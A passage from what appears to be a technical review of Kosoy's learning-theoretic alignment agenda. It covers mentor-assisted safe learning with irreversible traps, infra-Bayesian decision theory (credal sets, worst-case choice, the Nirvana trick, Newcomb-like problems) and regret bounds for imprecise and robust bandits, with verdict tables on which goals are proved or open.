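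Metacognition cannot remove either obstacle completely. The agent cannot work out by computation alone whether A or B is the fatal action, because that depends on the world. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, an agent that learns from running programs can't solve them quickly either. The proposal depends on real planning problems having patterns that such an agent can find, and nobody has yet shown which patterns would be enough.

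Kosoy also asks how good a plan an efficient algorithm can guarantee. For many NP-hard problems, computer scientists have a well-supported conjecture about the best achievable approximation, and she would like a similar one for planning with traps, but she does not propose one.

### Asking for help outside the agenda

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have since proved several theorems about learners that ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that receives an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds.

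The first result was that an agent cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe if it rarely asks a mentor for help. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and divide that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is which in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks for help in only a vanishing share of rounds never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there and is often wrong. Each wrong guess adds little risk, but over enough rounds catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

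The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but before taking an action it asks for help if the current input is unlike every input for which the mentor has recommended that action. This relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, which is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's chance of catastrophe over all rounds approaches the mentor's.

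That paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a world that its actions change permanently. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it could, even with infinitely many states. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, both the regret and the number of requests for help grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For $n=1$ and a million rounds, that is about 32,000 requests, ignoring constants. For $n=10$ it is more than half a million, and the share of rounds with a request would not fall to 1% until round $10^{44}$. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and finding one remains a major open problem.

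Both papers cite Kosoy's 2019 result. The later one calls it one of only two earlier works that use outside help to bound regret on reward in environments with irreversible changes, and lists the differences. Kosoy's method must update beliefs over a list of hypotheses, which quickly becomes impractical, and it needs a finite number of states, although a real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. But Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible policy even when its adviser is mediocre, while the Berkeley agent aims only to match its mentor, who may make mistakes. The regret bound in Kosoy's theorem depends on the number of hypotheses, and on the number of states only indirectly, through the reward lost to recoverable mistakes. Plaut and colleagues incorrectly write that it grows linearly with the number of states.

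*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) came closer to the agenda's starting point by modifying AIXI. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a very bad reward, $-L$, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, an unfamiliar scheme can improve its rewards only slightly but could make them far worse. If $L$ is 1,000, a 1% chance of receiving $-L$ lowers the expected reward by 10, more than any single reward could make up for. When the agent's expected value falls too low, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them.

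Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor in all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ rounds. They also prove that the agent, when acting on its own, will not be the first to cause any event that a sufficiently short program can recognise. The guarantee does not cover harm that takes a long program to recognise. The mentors also have to stay involved for a long time. With a discount rate of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem still has them acting about 70% of the time around the millionth round. Like AIXI, the agent is uncomputable if it considers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen do not mention Kosoy in their review of related work.

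| | Kosoy, 2019 | Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | A finite list, each with finitely many states | Infinitely many states, with similar states behaving similarly | Any countable list that includes the true world |
| Requirement on the helper | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Avoids whatever the agent should avoid |
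| Agent's performance approaches | The best possible policy | The mentor's | At least the best mentor's |
| Main obstacle to use | Bound grows steeply with the number of hypotheses | Very slow learning when states are complex | Uncomputable in the general case |

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies learning without a mentor when some mistakes are irreparable. It presents two impossibility results and a cautious algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time when the inputs come from a fixed distribution.

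The Berkeley results suggest that Kosoy chose an important problem early, but they are weak evidence that her solution was influential. Plaut and colleagues compare their work with her paper but base their proofs on other work. They are also fairly close to her intellectually, since an AI safety centre supported the 2025 paper.

### Verdicts

| Target | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A regret bound that covers traps without outside help or prior knowledge | Refuted | The example with actions A and B |
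| A regret bound that covers traps with an adviser's help | Partly proved | Kosoy's 2019 theorem, for small finite classes and an adviser who never makes a fatal mistake |
| Fast planning that comes close to the best average result | Refuted | NP-hard in general, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution |
| The best approximation that a fast planner can guarantee | Not begun | Kosoy has posed the question |
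| Safe exploration outwards from a known baseline | Conjectured | The expanding safety envelope has no theorem |
| Better planning by learning from the outputs of programs | Conjectured | Metacognitive agents have a motivation and possible starting points |

Considering the Berkeley theorems would not change the second verdict. They remove the limit on the number of states or hypotheses, but their benchmark for the agent is its mentors' performance. Kosoy wanted agents that could eventually do much better than the people advising them, which her 2019 theorem allows.

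## Infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses are all wrong

Kosoy's 2019 theorem on asking for help assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right, as do most theorems about learning from rewards. No agent in the real world meets this assumption. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is her main attempt to do without it.

### Why the true world is not on the list

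An agent has to compute what each of its hypotheses predicts, so every hypothesis must be simpler than the agent, and therefore simpler than the world that contains the agent. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gave another reason why the hypotheses can't be exactly right. If someone told an agent exactly what it was about to do, it could do the opposite. Similarly, if two agents simulate each other, neither simulation ever finishes.

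Brittany Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. A reader objected that a learner can sometimes identify the truth without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every network of points. The number is either the size of the largest group in which every two points are connected or the size of the largest group in which no two are. Both take impossibly long to compute for large networks. But a learner can tell the two rules apart by asking about a network of 50 points that are all connected to each other, where the first rule gives 50 and the second gives 1. The reply in the comments was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right about the universe, although the objection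 shows that complexity alone doesn't make a hypothesis unlearnable.

A Bayesian agent's predictions eventually match the real probabilities as long as it gives the true hypothesis some initial weight, however small. If the true hypothesis is missing, the predictions may never converge. Gelb's example is an agent that assumes it is watching a coin with a fixed unknown bias, when the sequence is really 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. By the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, and the next run consists entirely of the other side. Each run is twice as long as the one before, so the agent stays wrong for longer each time.

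Errors about one part of the world can also ruin predictions about another. Suppose the odd-numbered bits of a sequence are always 1, and the even-numbered bits are 0 nine times out of ten. An agent starts with equal belief in two hypotheses. One is right about the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair coin flips. The other treats the even bits as fair coin flips but expects 90% of the odd bits to be 1. After 200 bits, the agent will typically consider the second hypothesis billions of times more likely, because it predicts the odd bits so much better. The agent becomes almost certain that the even bits are fair coin flips, even though its other hypothesis was right about them.

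Learning theorists have a well-developed theory of nonrealizability, where none of the learner's hypotheses is true, for classification and prediction, but much less for agents that act. Even for a Bayesian agent that only observes, the best result Kosoy and Appel found assumes that the world settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy told Filan that physical systems do this when they reach thermodynamic equilibrium, which for the universe means heat death.

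### Credal sets and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, published their answer in 2020 as a sequence of online posts. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the sequence grew out of five months of work on Kosoy's earlier posts about incomplete models. Kosoy supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled in the proofs and wrote everything up. They now recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers instead, because the original sequence uses obsolete notation and is hard to learn from.

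The main idea is that a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "the even bits are 0 nine times out of ten" corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that agree with it about the even bits, whatever they imply about the odd ones. Such a set is called a *credal set*, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that it includes its boundary, and convex means that it includes every mixture of its members. For a single coin toss, a credal set is an interval, such as "the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6".

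An agent can't calculate one expected utility from a credal set, because each distribution in it gives a different answer. Infra-Bayesian agents use the lowest. They choose the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in C(\pi)}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[U],$$

where $U$ is utility and $C(\pi)$ is the set of distributions over histories that could result from following $\pi$. Kosoy and Appel imagine an adversary called Murphy who sees the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution in the set.

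Suppose a coin's probability of heads, $p$, is fixed somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a correct guess and costs $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who considers every bias in the interval equally likely expects to gain 5 cents by guessing heads, and takes the bet. The infra-Bayesian declines, because guessing heads loses 16 cents on average if $p$ is 0.4, and guessing tails loses as much if $p$ is 0.6. If a correct guess paid $1.60, it would accept, because it would expect to gain at least 4 cents whatever the bias.

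In episode 14 of AXRP (2022), Filan asked Kosoy what would be lost by averaging over the set. She answered that any average turns the agent back into an ordinary Bayesian, whose guarantees cover only worlds that match its prior. The worst-case rule guarantees that, in every world in the set, the agent's expected utility will be at least the minimum it calculated.

Gelb illustrates the difference with a predictor called Omega, who asks one of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer has a 50% chance of being yes, and the bet has the same terms as the coin bet. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his guess has no effect on the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents and plays. But Omega knows both answers and what Bob would guess, and picks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses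 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever guesses she plans to make, she expects a loss under some distribution in the set, so she declines. Bob could also avoid the loss, but only by believing in a strange connection between his guess and the truth.

The agent doesn't rely on one credal set. It has a prior over many of them, just as a Bayesian has a prior over many distributions. If hypothesis $i$ has prior weight $\zeta_i$, the agent maximises

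$$\sum_i \zeta_i \min_{P\in C_i(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[U].$$

The agent is therefore pessimistic within each hypothesis, but it weighs the hypotheses against each other in the ordinary way. The hope is that one of them is a true partial description of the world and the agent will learn to use it.

### How updating breaks a plan

Now suppose the player watches one toss of the coin and can then bet on a second, again winning $1.10 for a correct guess and losing $1 for a wrong one. The best plan beforehand is to bet that the second toss will match the first. A bias toward tails makes this bet worse after heads but better after tails, and the overall chance of a match, $p^2+(1-p)^2$, is never below one half. The plan is therefore worth at least 5 cents on average, whatever the bias.

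Then the first toss lands heads. The obvious way to learn from this is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. Each distribution assumes a fixed bias, which the toss doesn't change, so the player still has the same interval, calculates that betting on heads could lose 16 cents on average, and declines. The same happens after tails, so the player never bets and gives up a plan it knew was worth at least 5 cents.

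Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*, meaning that the agent's choice after an observation contradicts the best plan it made beforehand. The separate updates discarded the probability each distribution had assigned to the observation, and also what the player stood to gain or lose in the branch that didn't happen. Those potential gains and losses were what made the plan a good hedge.

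### Keeping the branch that did not happen

Kosoy and Appel keep both pieces. They replace each probability distribution with a pair $(m,b)$. The first part, $m$, is the distribution scaled down by the probability it gave to what the agent saw. The second part, $b$, is the expected utility from branches that didn't occur. An *infradistribution* is a closed convex set of such pairs that meets some further technical conditions. The value of an action that leads to utility $f$ is

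$$\min_{(m,b)}\left(\int f\,dm + b\right).$$

The table applies this to the coin after the first toss lands heads. The player had planned to bet on tails if it saw tails, so $b$ is the expected value of that bet multiplied by the chance of making it.

| Probability of heads | Weight of this branch | Value carried from the tails branch | Total if the player bets on heads | Total if the player declines |
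|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | +15.6 cents | +9.2 cents | +15.6 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +2.5 cents | +5.0 cents | +2.5 cents |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −6.4 cents | +9.2 cents | −6.4 cents |

Betting on heads has a worst case of +5 cents, declining has one of −6.4 cents, and betting on tails has one of −16 cents. The player bets on heads, as planned. (Kosoy and Appel scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so in their version $b$ is never negative. They also rescale everything after the update, which doesn't affect the choice.)

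Their example has two possible worlds in which the agent sees a fair coin and names a side. The first world pays 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the second, tails pays 0.5 whatever the agent answers, while heads pays 1 for answering "tails" and 0 for answering "heads". When the coin shows heads, each answer pays 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so an agent that updated each world separately would be indifferent. But if the agent would have answered "tails" on tails, that branch contributes 0.5 to its expected payoff in the first world and only 0.25 in the second. It should therefore answer "tails" on heads too, because that answer pays in the second world, where it has less.

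A Bayesian can update its beliefs without considering what it wants, but with this repair, an infra-Bayesian agent's update depends on its utility function and on what it would have done in other branches. The agent also has to calculate the value of those branches, and adamShimi (2021) points out in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* that the update rule doesn't help with that. The calculation is easy for two coin tosses but could be enormous for an agent with a long life.

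### Worlds that predict the agent

Newcomb's problem is a natural test for a theory of nonrealizability, because an agent can't fully model a predictor that fully models the agent. In the usual version, one box always holds $1,000, and a second, closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expects the player to leave the first box behind.

The agent's hypotheses describe how the world responds to its actions, so the agent can't directly specify that the predictor will be right. It can only leave the prediction open and let Murphy choose it. At first, this leads the agent to wrongly take both boxes, which guarantees $1,000. If it took only the closed box, Murphy would choose a prediction that leaves that box empty, and the agent would get nothing.

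Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule, which they call the Nirvana trick, that gives the agent infinite reward whenever its action contradicts the prediction. Murphy chooses whatever is worst for the agent, so Murphy now always makes the correct prediction. Taking only the closed box then yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box. The rule never conflicts with what the agent sees, because a perfect predictor is never wrong.

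The trick looks like a cheat, and Kosoy told Filan that she had introduced it as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found a more natural interpretation. If a credal set can be empty, an empty set can represent an event that the hypothesis rules out, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. According to a later comment on the sequence, the trick went from a "weird hack that happens to work" to a direct consequence of the cleanest version of the mathematics.

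An infra-Bayesian agent uses both the Nirvana trick and the update rule in counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay expects to gain $499,950. After heads, an ordinary Bayesian considers only the $100 loss and refuses. An infra-Bayesian still counts the value of the tails branch, which is $500,000 if Omega predicted payment and zero if Omega predicted refusal. The Nirvana trick excludes wrong predictions, so the agent pays, because paying is worth $499,950 and refusing is worth nothing.

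This behaviour fits updateless decision theory, the idea that an agent should follow whichever policy looked best before it observed anything. Kosoy told Filan that nobody had fully formalised that idea before. She also said that if such a problem repeats and the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis, the agent's payoff converges to what an updateless agent would get.

The result holds only if the world does not punish the agent for what it would do in a situation that has zero probability of occurring, a condition Kosoy and Appel call *pseudocausality*. A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes breaks this condition. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box after seeing the million. If it expects the agent to take both, the agent never sees a full large box, so the prediction is never tested and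 the Nirvana rule never applies.

Kosoy described two ways around this and called both "a little hacky". One gives impossible situations an infinitesimal probability, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. The other adds a little randomness to the agent's actions, so that every relevant situation sometimes occurs. Learning algorithms often need some randomness to explore anyway, but she saw no deeper reason for it. She also left open whether the limit is a defect, since any theory of decisions has to exclude some unfair problems, such as a world designed to punish one particular agent however well it reasons.

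### What was already known

Much of infra-Bayesianism's foundation predates it. Economists and decision theorists had used sets of probability distributions and worst-case choice for decades, and Peter Walley and Shige Peng had developed mathematical theories of imprecise probability. adamShimi reports that Kosoy and Appel learned of Walley's and Peng's work only after finishing most of their own.

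The update rule wasn't entirely new either. Kosoy said in the 2022 AXRP interview, and again in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent one. Gilboa and Schmeidler stated theirs as an ordering of policies. Kosoy and Appel used sets of pairs, which was useful because these are easier to combine with the rest of learning theory.

Kosoy claims two larger contributions: combining imprecise probability with the theory of learning from rewards, and applying it to worlds that contain predictors. In 2023 she wrote that she didn't know how to get the result about predictors from any other approach to nonrealizability. She thought the same was true of infra-Bayesian physicalism, which builds on this theory.

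Kosoy and Appel also proved many structural results, including versions of Bayes' theorem, conditional probability and other standard tools for infradistributions. The most useful is probably a duality theorem, which shows that an infradistribution can be described without sets, as a rule that assigns a value to every possible pattern of payoffs. For an ordinary probability distribution, the value of an average of two bets is the average of their values. For an infradistribution, it can be higher. With the coin from before, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents in the worst case, and so is one that pays $1 on tails. But half of each ticket together pays 50 cents whichever way the coin lands. Hedging can therefore raise the value, and mathematicians call a function with this property concave.

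Another line of work treats credal sets as statements in a logic. The overlap of two sets represents "and", and the smallest convex set containing both represents "or". In 2021, Kosoy hoped that some questions would be easier to compute in this logic than in classical logic, but had not proved anything about this. In 2023, a richer version of the logic still lacked a complete definition because of technical difficulties.

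### Is the agent too pessimistic?

An infra-Bayesian agent expects the worst only within each hypothesis. This is the usual reply to the objection that an agent that always expects the worst might never leave the house, since it can't rule out a fatal accident outside. The agent can also have a hypothesis that caps the chance of an accident, learn that this hypothesis fits, and plan accordingly. It treats only the part of the world it can't learn about as hostile.

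A reader of the sequence argued the point using the example of an agent that is playing a slot machine while a meteor might be about to hit. Appel argued that if the agent gives 95% probability to a normal game and 5% to "anything could happen", the second hypothesis doesn't affect its choice of action, because in the worst case it dies whatever it does. The reader answered that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, would still be worth something if the meteor came. Appel replied that the agent would then say goodbye only if it lost very little in the normal world by doing so, but conceded that an agent that only had a credal set including the meteor, without assigning it a probability, would spend a lot of time on goodbyes.

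How sensible the theory is therefore depends on the prior over credal sets. The pessimism does little harm if the prior contains enough informative hypotheses. But if the only true hypotheses are vague, the guarantee still holds but may be almost trivial. Finding a good prior is Problem 1 of the agenda, and infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve it.

Someone else asked why the agent should assume the worst rather than the best, since an optimistic agent with the opposite of the Nirvana trick would handle Newcomb's problem just as well. Kosoy answered that worst-case reasoning guarantees that if the true world fits a hypothesis the agent can learn, the agent eventually gets at least the utility that hypothesis implies. Best-case reasoning provides no similar guarantee, because the true world may be much worse than the best one the hypothesis allows. This is a good reason to use worst-case reasoning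 if the goal is to prove safety theorems, but a weaker argument that a rational agent must think this way.

### Is the Newcomb result trivial?

A reader pointed out that an agent could get the same answer without the Nirvana trick by giving zero probability to worlds where the predictor is wrong and choosing the action with the best expected outcome conditional on taking it. This is *evidential decision theory*, which also recommends taking only the closed box. The reply was that the two approaches agree exactly on Newcomb's problem but not on counterfactual mugging. After seeing heads, an evidential agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay.

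So the objection does show that Newcomb's problem is weak evidence for the theory. Counterfactual mugging is better evidence, because the result there depends on the update rule. Another critic argued that the theory's failure on the transparent-box problem shows that it describes only the statistics of a world, not how the world's parts produce success. Kosoy disagreed. She expects an infra-Bayesian agent to learn such problems much faster than by blind trial and error, because its hypotheses reflect their structure. But she granted that the agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn from experience, which rules out some problems that a purely logical reasoner might solve.

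### What such an agent can learn

The sequence defined what it means for an infra-Bayesian agent to learn, but established much less about when learning is possible. One commentator wrote that the conditions for learnability were, as far as he knew, still "pretty wide open". Kosoy agreed that the question needed work but thought something like the absence of traps was clearly sufficient.

She gave an easily checked case with finitely many hypotheses and a world that resets after each episode. Each hypothesis has a best policy with a guaranteed minimum value, so the agent can treat these policies as levers on a slot machine. Existing algorithms do almost as well as the best lever even when an adversary sets the payoffs. If one of the hypotheses is true, its policy earns at least the guaranteed minimum on average, and over many episodes the agent approaches or exceeds that minimum. This settles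 the simplest case without requiring the agent to know the exact world, though learning would be slow with many hypotheses. Regret bounds for richer cases came later.

A standard theorem also carries over to infra-Bayesianism. If some agent can learn every hypothesis in a countable class, an agent that does best on average over that class will learn them too, as long as its prior gives each hypothesis some weight. This justifies using a prior but doesn't help identify which classes are learnable.

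### Can learning justify the worst-case rule?

Infra-Bayesianism takes the worst-case rule as a postulate. Decision theorists have long tried to derive such rules from axioms about reasonable preferences, but Kosoy has suggested arguing from which rules an agent can learn to follow. She knows that some combinations of rules fail this test. She also sets aside rules under which adding possibilities to a set never makes it look worse, because an agent using one effectively assumes that nature will help it.

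It is an open problem whether any learnable rule exists outside the family that contains the worst-case rule. If none exists, the worst-case rule would have a new justification, while finding one would lead to a more general theory. Kosoy posed the question without answering it, and no proof that none exists has been published.

In the meantime she has a weaker defence. *Minimax regret*, a rival rule that minimises the largest possible regret, becomes the worst-case rule if the hypotheses can depend on the agent's utility function. She has also described an unpublished theorem that almost any performance guarantee one might want can be written as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. These results show that the worst-case rule is flexible, but not that it is correct. The flexibility also weakens the claim that the rule guides action, because the choice of hypotheses then determines most of the decision.

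### Nonrealizability, scored

The 2023 target was a theory of guarantees for agents that learn by acting when the true world is outside their hypothesis class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also treats such guarantees as the main motivation for the framework. Infra-Bayesianism assumes that the agent has a true and useful partial description of the world, rather than an exact one. This assumption is much weaker, and a real agent might satisfy it. But it is still an assumption about the hypothesis class, and nobody has yet shown a class that is both rich enough for the real world and efficient to learn.

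The theory has at least one serious competitor, agnostic learning, which assumes that every hypothesis is wrong and gives guarantees that weaken as the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis grows. Kosoy shows in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that such guarantees can be rewritten in infra-Bayesian terms. This makes infra-Bayesianism a good common language for the problem, even if some of the eventual theorems come from elsewhere.

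| Target | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| An update rule for imprecise beliefs that never contradicts the agent's earlier plan | Proved | The 2020 sequence, though Gilboa and Schmeidler had an equivalent rule |
| A formal treatment of worlds that predict the agent | Partly proved | Works for pseudocausal problems and needs awkward additions for the rest |
| A justification of the worst-case rule from learnability | Conjectured | Kosoy has posed the problem but not solved it |
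| Guarantees for agents whose hypothesis class excludes the true world | Partly proved | They require a true partial description, and efficient learning of rich classes remains open |

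## Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners

By 2020 infra-Bayesianism had rules for making decisions and updating beliefs, but very few results on how quickly an agent could learn. Kosoy began to work on this question in her master's thesis at the Hebrew University, supervised by Shai Shalev-Shwartz. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies slot machines whose levers each have a credal set (a set of probability distributions) instead of fixed odds.

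### Levers without fixed odds

Each lever has a fixed credal set that the learner doesn't know. In every round, an imaginary adversary picks a distribution from the chosen lever's set, and the adversary's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner then sees the full outcome as well as the reward.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights afresh each day. Two roads run from a residential district, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but nobody can predict how many will be to the beach and how many to the cinema. A hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split.

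Neither of the two standard theories covers this case. The theory of levers with fixed odds fails because the split changes from day to day. The theory of adversarial levers allows such changes, but with infinitely many levers it works only if the reward depends on the choice in some regular way. That condition may not hold here, because drivers may suddenly change their habits when a red light gets too long.

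In exchange for weaker assumptions, Kosoy accepts a weaker kind of regret. She compares the learner with the best reward that anyone could guarantee if they knew the credal sets. For a hypothesis $H$ and $N$ rounds,

$$\text{Regret}_N=N\cdot\max_{x}\min_{P\in H(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\min_{\text{adversary}}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\Big],$$

where $x$ ranges over the levers. Suppose the best light setting keeps the average wait below 40 seconds however the residents split their trips. The learner has to approach 40 seconds, even if some other setting would have achieved 25 seconds with the splits that actually occurred.

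Her algorithm relies on optimism about which hypothesis is true, combined with pessimism within each hypothesis:

1. Keep a set of hypotheses that fit the data, starting with all of them.
2. Find the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and pull the lever that is best under it.
3. Keep pulling that lever until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set substantially.
4. Discard the hypotheses that are too far from the average outcome, and go back to step 2.

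This works because the learner picks the available hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward, which is at least as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. As long as the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the learner therefore earns at least the reward guaranteed by the true one. If they stop fitting, the learner can rule out some hypotheses, which it can do only a limited number of times.

### The bound and its limits

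Kosoy proves that, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret grows no faster than

$$\frac{R\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}}{S}\sqrt{N}+D_Z^2\,C.$$

$D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of equations defining each credal set, and $C$ is the range of possible rewards. $R$ measures, roughly, how unevenly the equations respond to changes in the unknown quantities. $S$ is the sine of an angle. It is small when data can nearly satisfy a hypothesis's equations while being far from every distribution the hypothesis allows. $R$ and $S$ are harmless in some natural cases. For example, if each outcome unfolds in $n$ stages and the hypotheses give the odds for some of the stages, $S$ is 1, its best value, and $R$ is at most $4n$.

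She also proves a bound that grows only logarithmically in $N$ when a clear gap separates hypotheses that recommend different levers. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt{N}$ is 1,000 and $\ln N$ is about 14, but the logarithmic bound multiplies $\ln N$ by much higher powers of the other quantities.

Lower bounds show that some of this dependence is unavoidable. Regret must grow at least in proportion to $D_Z$, which follows from earlier work on ordinary linear bandits. It must also grow at least about as fast as the square root of $1/S$ and the cube root of $R$. These rates are still far below the upper bound, and Kosoy doesn't know whether $D_W$ needs to appear at all. For ordinary linear bandits, which her framework includes, her bound grows with the square of the dimension, while an older algorithm achieves linear growth.

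The main restriction is that equations must define the credal sets. A hypothesis can fix the average total of two kinds of trip, but it can't just set a minimum for that average. With only two possible outcomes, such as heads and tails, a credal set must therefore contain either a single probability of heads or every possible one. The theorem doesn't cover the coin from the previous section, whose probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6.

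Kosoy shows that she couldn't simply drop this restriction. In one family of bandits where inequalities define the hypotheses, regret must grow at least as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $N$ is the number of rounds and $D$ is the dimension. For $D=21$ the exponent is 0.9, so the bound over a million rounds is about 250,000, ignoring constants. The family is simple to describe, but the exponent approaches 1 as $D$ grows, so learning becomes extremely slow in high dimensions.

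### Measuring how hard a problem is to learn

Kosoy and Appel then looked for a theory that would cover every kind of credal set. They started from an idea in mainstream learning theory, the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Foster, Kakade and colleagues introduced in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). The coefficient measures how hard it is to learn to act well with a given hypothesis class.

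The idea is that in every round a good learner should either earn nearly the best possible reward or find out something useful. Suppose the learner's current estimate of the world is $\bar M$. It picks a probability distribution $p$ over its actions, and an opponent then looks for a hypothesis under which $p$ earns little, but which the learner could barely tell apart from $\bar M$ by acting that way. In the version from Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, the coefficient is

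$$\min_{p}\max_{M}\Big\{\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[f^M(a)]\ :\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Here $f^M(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ under hypothesis $M$. $D$ is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

Suppose a machine has 100 levers. The learner estimates that each pays a dollar half the time, but it also considers 100 other hypotheses, each with a different lever that pays 60% of the time. The squared distance between a 50% lever and a 60% lever is only about 0.005. However the learner divides its pulls, it pulls some lever at most 1% of the time, so it hardly ever gets evidence about that lever. With $\varepsilon^2=0.001$, the coefficient is 0.099, a loss of almost 10 cents a round.

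Suppose there is also a lever that pays nothing but displays the number of the best lever, if there is one. Pulling it slightly more than 0.1% of the time is enough to detect any of the 100 alternatives, and costs about a twentieth of a cent per round. The coefficient falls to roughly 0.0005. The original levers are unchanged, but the problem is much easier because the learner can find the best lever while giving up very little money.

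### The robust version

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended this theory to hypotheses that give a set of probability distributions for each action. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, whose behaviour may depend on what the robot did last week.

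Appel and Kosoy had to change the coefficient in three ways. First, they replaced the ordinary distance with a one-sided one, because a hypothesis with a large credal set can fit many different worlds. This distance is small when some distribution in the hypothesis's set is close to the learner's estimate, whatever else the set contains. Second, they redefined the loss as the difference between the reward that the hypothesis guarantees and the reward that the learner expects under its own estimate. Third, they softened the cutoff $\varepsilon^2$, so that a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts at half weight. They call the result the *fuzzy* decision-estimation coefficient.

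To produce the learner's estimates, Appel and Kosoy built an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor who bets against the market's forecast whenever it conflicts with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more money than the market contains, which is impossible, so the forecasts must become accurate. With 99% probability, the total squared error stays below about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and about 19 for a million.

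Accurate forecasts would be enough in ordinary learning theory, but with credal sets a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. Suppose the hypothesis is that a lever gives an average reward of at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is always consistent with the hypothesis, even though it is always too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore added a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

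Their main theorem combines these parts. If $\beta$ caps the total forecasting error, $\alpha$ caps the total overestimate of the reward, and these caps hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, then over $T$ rounds

$$\text{Regret}_T\le 2T\cdot\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the fuzzy coefficient. They also prove a lower bound, which is weaker than the one for ordinary hypotheses. The table compares the two, leaving out constants, logarithms and the cost of estimation.

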